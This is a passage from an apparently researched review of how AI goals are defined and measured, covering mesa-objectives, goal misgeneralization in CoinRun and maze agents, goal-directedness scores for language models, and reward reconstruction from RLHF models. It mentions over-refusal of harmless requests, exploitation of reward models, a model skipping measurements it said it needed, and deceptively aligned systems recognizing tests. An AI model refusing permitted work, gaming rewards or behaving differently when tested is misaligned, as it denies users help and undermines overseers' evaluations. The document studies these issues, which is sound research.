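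Measuring capability against the base objective instead does not help, because an incapable model's behavioral objective differs from the base objective. Every failure of capability robustness is therefore still a failure of objective robustness.

Hubinger's explanation falls between two of these cases. He intended "the optimal policy for a behavioral objective" to mean how the agent would act if it never made mistakes, which requires a standard for what counts as a mistake. His more rigorous version uses perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with infinite data, which has no such standard unless someone adds one.

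The definitions are still useful, though the dilemma shows that they are incomplete. Koch and Langosco placed failures on a spectrum, from agents that become inept to agents that skillfully pursue something unwanted. The ends of that spectrum are easy to tell apart, and the skillful failures are more dangerous. Koch and Langosco also warned that a powerful system might run on a complicated mix of habits that worked in training, in which case no simple objective would predict its behavior well.

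### Defining intent by the mesa-objective

A month later, in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Abram Demski (2021) proposed redefining intent alignment so that an agent is intent aligned if the optimal policy for its *mesa-objective* would be good for humans. He thought the behavioral objective was an odd basis for defining intent because it describes a system's actual impact. Under his definition, inner and outer alignment would directly imply intent alignment, and a new term, *inner robustness*, would describe an agent that still performs well on its mesa-objective after a distributional shift.

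This definition allows a system to fail at its own goal, but it applies only to systems that have a mesa-objective. Koch agreed that intent shouldn't be defined purely by behavior but objected to this restriction, since he didn't expect mesa-optimizers to appear in practice. He argued that humans could not act intentionally if intentional behavior required an explicit mesa-objective. He wanted a notion of intent that also covered messier goals, such as competing internal representations, heuristics and proxies that together determine behavior.

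An example about three prisoners, from an earlier debate, shows why these middle cases matter. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans an escape. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on his escape for one. Bob's life as a whole doesn't look like the pursuit of escape, but his jailers should guard him almost as closely as they guard Alice. Mikulik wrote that he usually meant such middle cases by "mesa-optimizer", although the paper's definition doesn't strictly cover them.

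Demski suggested that an agent with a messier goal could assign expected values to many events and keep adjusting those values to make them consistent, without storing a utility function. Values it rarely revises would act like final goals, and values it revises easily would act like means. The agent would have no single mesa-objective to find, but researchers could still study its values by examining its internal structure.

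### Harris's reversal

Edouard Harris tried to define mesa-objectives and behavioral objectives precisely using Amin and Singh's omnipotent experimenter, who can place an agent in any environment. He first proposed that a mesa-objective is any objective consistent with the agent's behavior in *every* possible environment, and a behavioral objective is any objective consistent with its behavior in *some* of them. Under these definitions, an agent that performs poorly on an apparent goal might simply never have had that goal.

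He later said he had the definitions "exactly backwards". The behavioral objective should be defined over all environments, which fits the 2019 definition better. The mesa-objective should be defined over a subset of them, because a mesa-optimizer can act against its own goal. For example, a person may want above all to be happy and still do things that make them unhappy.

Under the revised definitions, a system can have a clear mesa-objective and no informative behavioral objective. Suppose every room in a set of mazes is either red or blue, and an agent always goes to red rooms in small mazes and blue rooms in large ones. If rewards can depend only on color, red must be worth at least as much as blue to explain the agent's choices in small mazes, and blue at least as much as red to explain its choices in large ones. Only a constant reward fits its behavior across all the mazes, although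 "reach red" fits its behavior in the small ones. Harris concluded that nobody should speak of "the" mesa-objective of a system without saying which situations it applies to.

But both versions still define the mesa-objective by behavior, whereas in the 2019 paper it is the criterion used in an internal search. Under either version, a system with only a habit of heading for red would count as having a mesa-objective. Koch had already suggested that a mesa-objective could apply to a limited set of environments, as long as it was also a function of the model's internal features. He also doubted that anyone can cleanly separate an agent from its environment. Harris replied that the boundary may be arbitrary, but that a definition of a mesa-objective has to specify whose objective it is.

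### Talking about generalization instead

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, preferred to divide up the alignment problem without referring to objectives. In his *generalization-focused* approach, the first task is to get the model to behave as people want during training, and the second is to ensure that it still behaves acceptably in new situations. Neither task requires the model to have a mesa-objective. The first is also easier than Hubinger's outer alignment, which concerns what a base objective would reward in the limit of infinite data.

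Demski asked how Shah could define "acceptable" without referring to intent. Shah answered that he didn't hope to avoid intent, and was happy for "acceptable" to mean "trying to do what we want". He objected to the usual picture of a mesa-objective as a simple function that the system maximizes, or the output of a particular neuron, which he expected not to fit the systems people actually build. He also thought developers could require acceptable behavior on inputs reasonably likely to occur, whereas a mesa-objective, as people normally use the term, has to apply to every input.

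Shah's approach therefore postpones the question of what a goal is. As Demski pointed out, judging whether a model's reasons are acceptable takes about the same understanding of its internals as extracting a mesa-objective. The Sokoban network partly supports each side. It plans internally, contrary to what Koch and Shah expected of trained systems in general, but its plans don't follow from a single neat objective.

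### Systems that play alike

Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two tic-tac-toe players, one that uses the rules to work out the best move by considering every continuation and one that looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically, but only the first seems goal-directed.

Adam Shimi argued in 2020 that this intuition is misleading, and that two systems that behave alike in every situation are equally goal-directed. He reasoned that researchers care about goal-directedness because it bears on whether AI is safe and competitive, which depends only on behavior. In his view, inspecting a system's internals helps to work out how goal-directed it is but shouldn't be part of the definition.

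Richard Ngo compared goal-directedness to anger. Anger helps predict whether someone will throw a punch, but a person can pretend to be angry, and two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous. Shimi replied that if someone would act exactly the same either way, the difference between real and pretended anger doesn't matter for predicting the punch. He conceded that his original argument probably failed, because a property can help predict behavior without being defined by it. Another critic made the same point by arguing that goals may cause behavior and that different causes can have the same effect.

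Ngo also doubted that hypothetical pairs of systems with identical behavior but very different reasoning should guide the definition, because nobody will encounter such a pair of generally intelligent systems. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which searches through possible games. The network it uses to evaluate positions also plays well without the search. An observer who saw only a limited set of games would struggle to tell whether the full program or the network alone was playing, but knowing which it was would help the observer predict moves in new positions.

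Shimi (2021), in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, softened his position. He denied being a behaviorist, since the intentional stance does ascribe beliefs and desires, and he accepted that structural knowledge is probably necessary in practice. He still argued that even a structural definition has to specify which behaviors the structure would produce, so it is worth describing those behaviors first. A commenter objected that a goal-directed system could temporarily imitate any behavior in order to deceive. Shimi replied that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it. As with the paperclip maker, this reply defends the definition but doesn't help anyone who has to judge the system before release.

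### Interpretationism about AI goals

Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether language models have beliefs and desires. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. On this view, very simple systems can have desires. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes a *pure* version, which requires nothing more, from a *supplemented* version, which adds background conditions. One reason to add conditions is that thermometers might have beliefs and desires under some pure versions, much as bottle caps have objectives under the 2019 definition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that all viable interpretationist theories ascribe beliefs and desires to language agents,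 which are programs that use a language model to plan and act.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers avoids the question of whether models have real desires by describing them as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's explanation that quasi-belief is defined the way interpretationism defines belief, but without any claim that this is what belief is. The behavioral objective is a stipulated notion of the same kind, so someone can say that a model has one without claiming that it wants anything.

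For AI safety, however, Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, favors examining a system's internals. He contrasts the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose interpreter works from behavior alone, with David Lewis, who allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about a person. Researchers can similarly interpret a neural network from its weights, activations and history as well as its inputs and outputs. But behavior still helps determine which internal states count as goals. Chalmers suggests that desiring something plausibly consists partly in acting in ways one believes will bring it about.

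One of Chalmers's examples shows how hard it is to find a goal inside a model. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters its user. The model might have an explicit goal of being sycophantic, or the feature might only track a tendency to behave that way. Chalmers thinks the results don't settle which. It is also not obvious how to find goals with *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train to read information from a network's activations. Researchers can train a probe to read a network's representation of an Othello board because they know where the pieces are, but they have no known goals to train a probe on.

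In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. They regard the internal evidence as stronger, because researchers can inspect language models completely but have much less behavioral evidence about them than about people.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, dispute this. They argue that a probe may find a state that guides what a model does without showing whether the model believes something or merely accepts it for present purposes. An observer can tell these apart in a person by changing the evidence and the practical stakes and watching whether the attitude changes. They recommend studying models the same way across many realistic contexts, with internal methods in support. They also suggest that even perfect internal access may be neither necessary nor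 sufficient for identifying desires. Their proposal suits the messy, context-dependent goals that Koch had in mind. It is weakest against a deceptively aligned system, which would recognize some of those contexts as tests.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find technical and conceptual problems with both approaches and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) offers a more optimistic view, proposing interventions on systems to distinguish those that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store goal information and keep it stable.

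## Measuring the behavioral objectives of trained systems

Researchers have looked for behavioral objectives in trained systems ranging from video-game agents to language models. Some have shown convincingly that a system competently pursues something other than its training reward. But every measurement requires a set of candidate goals and an assumption about how goals produce behavior, and the result depends on both.

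Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used the term in experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They contrast an agent's behavioral objective with its *intended objective*, the reward function used to train it, which Hubinger and colleagues would call the base objective. Calling it "intended" assumes that the designers wrote the reward function they meant to write.

### Agents and devices

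To tell agents that head skillfully for the wrong place from those that just break down, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a test from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. It compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what a system did. An "agent" has a reward function and usually takes the best action for it. A "device" follows a fixed rule that links what it observes to what it does. Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

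$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, the probability that the system is an agent is $p_{\text{agt}}/(p_{\text{agt}} + p_{\text{dev}})$.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. The agent explanation fit better when the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, and also when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon even though 36 would have been enough. The device explanation fit much better when the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall. The only goals tested were the four balloons, so a "device" result means that none of them predicted the path as well as a simple rule did. The test did not include other goals one might propose, such as avoiding walls.

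Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward in a new environment combined with $p_{\text{agt}} > p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. For a system that passes, the observer can then work out how probable each behavioral objective is:

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R).$$

The 2019 definition left open which planner to assume and how to rank reward functions that fit the behavior equally well. Here, $p(\tau \mid R)$ specifies the planner and $\eta(R)$ provides the ranking. The device explanation also allows us to conclude that a system has no goal worth naming, which is the natural conclusion about the maze agent that wanders once the doors are blue.

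They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid where each candidate goal was to reach one particular square.

| Trajectory | −log p, agent | −log p, device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
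| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. The test sorts all four cases correctly, but the researchers scripted the trajectories to imitate different kinds of failure and did not use a trained network. In larger environments the calculation quickly becomes intractable, and it is hard to choose a sensible prior over objectives. Langosco and colleagues watched their trained agents, proposed a behavioral objective for them, and then tested some of the alternatives.

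### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

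"Move right" predicts this behavior much better than "get the coin", but not perfectly, since the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomization helped further.

A similar fix worked less well in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese. Agents that always found the cheese in the upper right corner during training kept going there after it moved. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

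Another maze experiment resembles Hubinger and colleagues' example of the red doors. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The training reward didn't favor color over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and how it learned.

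The agents can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to reward in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game that rewards opening chests, each of which takes one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the ratio was reversed in testing. In the tests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

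### The permeable wall

The goals "move right" and "go to the end wall" fit the CoinRun agents' behavior equally well as long as the wall is solid. To tell them apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right.

The network's internal estimates instead suggested that the goal was to reach the wall. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. Across 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to these estimates. If the actor had pursued the positions with the highest estimates, it would have stayed at the wall or come back to it.

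Anyone who took the network's critic for the agent's goal would therefore have predicted the wrong behavior. The critic helped train the actor, but the actor doesn't use it to choose moves. Nobody has shown that these agents search internally, so there is no reason to call the critic's values a mesa-objective. The result shows that inferring goals from internal estimates can mislead, but it leaves open whether a real mesa-objective would predict behavior. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it.

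### How well a goal predicts a policy

Tom Everitt, who had defended the intentional stance in 2019, later helped turn it into a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, including Everitt, define *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much better a candidate utility function predicts a policy than random guessing does. (A utility function plays the same role here as a reward function.) To get predictions from a utility function, they assume that the system achieves some level of success and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision this gives the Boltzmann-rational model, with a parameter $\beta$ for how reliably the system picks better actions:

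$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right].$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the predicted policy and $|A|$ the number of available actions.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. It moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, and the candidate utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Setting $\beta = \log 2$ predicts the 80% exactly, and the score is

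$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 - \log 0.5 \approx 0.19.$$

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

A mouse that moves *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese, because setting $\beta = -\log 2$ predicts its behavior just as well. This is the sign problem from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) again. MacDermott and colleagues accept it because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident. They suggest that anyone who dislikes the result could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random. The second mouse would then score −0.19 for getting cheese and 0.19 for avoiding it, which is intuitive if we already assume that mice try to succeed.

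The observer can also search a family of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a grid where the target region extended one to four squares in each direction from a corner. As the region grew, the score for the true reward fell, because success became easier and was weaker evidence of a goal, but the best score from the search stayed high. The policies always went to the nearest target squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted them better than the true reward did. A measured behavioral objective can therefore differ from the base objective even when the system is doing exactly what the base objective rewards.

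The result also depends on which variables the utility function can refer to. If it can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as with the bottle cap's trivial objective. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would therefore tell us little. If the allowed variables leave out the one the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

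### What a score leaves out

Rajcic and Søgaard develop this point with their example of a mouse, which might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and might or might not care whether it can eat the cheese today. Experiments can distinguish some of these goals, as the permeable wall did for two goals in CoinRun, but someone has to think of each alternative first. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly concludes that deciding which of a system's possible goals are meaningful requires a standard from outside the system.

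In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, the maze contains no cheese, so MEG is zero whatever the mouse does, even if it searches hard. That is a good reason not to read zero as "no goal", but MacDermott and colleagues already treat the score as a measure of evidence and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't prove there is no goal. The objection about several agents is harder to answer. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on the other's strategy, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

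They are equally skeptical of inspecting a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against interpretability in general, since networks can perform the same task with very different weights, and researchers more often study activations. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, did use activations. They fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-2-7B, giving some a training signal on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others on only one random token per sequence. A classifier could tell these apart even after fine-tuning on a different dataset. Xu and Rivera use sparse training signals as a proxy for goal-directedness because pursuing rare rewards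 should require foresight, but it is still unclear whether the difference the classifier detects has much to do with goals.

### Ability and effort

A system may also score badly because it can't do a task. Rajcic and Søgaard give partial credit on this point to Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, who compare a model's performance with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

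$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full ability}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers that a builder with those errors would choose. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated builder reaches 18 cm and the model reaches 17 cm. The model scores 2/3 because it gains 2 cm over random pairs, while the simulated builder gains 3 cm. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

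Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All of them took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then continued without doing so. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

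But the score concerns only the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that skips measurements might be making little effort, or it might be pursuing that other goal well. Identifying a behavioral objective would require telling these two cases apart.

### A language model and a useless key

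In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such competing influences in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to move one square at a time to a goal. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

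When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. About 97% of its moves were optimal, however, so the 75% covers few moves, some of which would head toward the key by chance. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the prompt doesn't always override this association. "Reach the goal" is still by far the best short description of the model's behavior, but it doesn't account for its tendency to go for the key.

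They also trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The best kind identified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal an average of less than two squares from their true positions, but was imprecise about walls. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one. Many mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map rather than from a different goal.

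The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one. The researchers could alter its behavior only by changing activations at all layers at once. The probes show where the model represents the goal square to be, but they don't identify anything that makes the model go there.

### Reconstructing a reward from a language model

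Most recent work that combines inverse reinforcement learning with language models does not try to measure the model's own objective. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews methods that build reward models from human data, and so infer what people want. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes reward functions as readable code to explain the behavior of other agents.

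*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, training a language model to imitate example text is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). One can then read a reward for each token from the trained model's probabilities, up to potential shaping. This reward is useful for further training, but it largely restates what the model already does, much like the bottle cap's objective.

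Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover the objective that a language model acquired through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward model of human preferences. They compare the model before this training, $\pi_0$, with the model after it, $\pi_E$, and assume that

$$\pi_E(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

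where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\beta$ a constant that limits how far training moves the model, and $Z(x)$ a factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the planner. It implies that responses which became more common have a higher reward. For each prompt, the researchers mix one response from the trained model with four from the original, and train a separate network to pick out the trained model's response. That network's score is the reconstructed reward.

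Beigi and colleagues ran the RLHF themselves with five known reward models, so they could check the reconstructed rewards against the true ones. The rank correlation between them was 0.81 to 0.89, and they ranked pairs of responses the same way in 83.8% to 87.8% of cases. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the reconstructed reward and compared the result with the RLHF model.

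| Model | Divergence from the RLHF model | True reward | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the RLHF model's responses | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the reconstructed reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| RLHF model | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

The new model recovers about 94% of the gain in true reward, and GPT-4, acting as judge, barely preferred the RLHF model's responses. The result looks less impressive when measured by divergence, because the original model was already close to the RLHF model and the new one closes only about half of that gap. DPO, which trains a model directly to favor the RLHF model's responses over the original's, did slightly better without producing a separate reward function.

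So the reconstructed reward is sufficient to produce similar behavior when training starts from the same model. This doesn't show that the RLHF model represents that reward, or that no other reward would do as well. Beigi and colleagues concede the second point and aim only for a reward that explains the change in behavior. The test also doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization. If researchers ran it on a CoinRun agent using only levels with the coin at the far right, a reward for moving right would correlate almost perfectly with the true reward, and an agent trained on it would play just like the original. The test could distinguish the two rewards only if it included levels with the coin elsewhere.

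The reconstruction may still help find faults. Beigi and colleagues broke the reward down into features and looked for those that contributed unusually much to responses that exploited the reward model, for example by padding an answer. Penalizing these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% and slightly increased refusals of harmful ones. However, the method can't tell from behavior alone which parts of the reward function are mistakes, so it needs roughly 100 to 500 examples that people have already labeled as exploitation.
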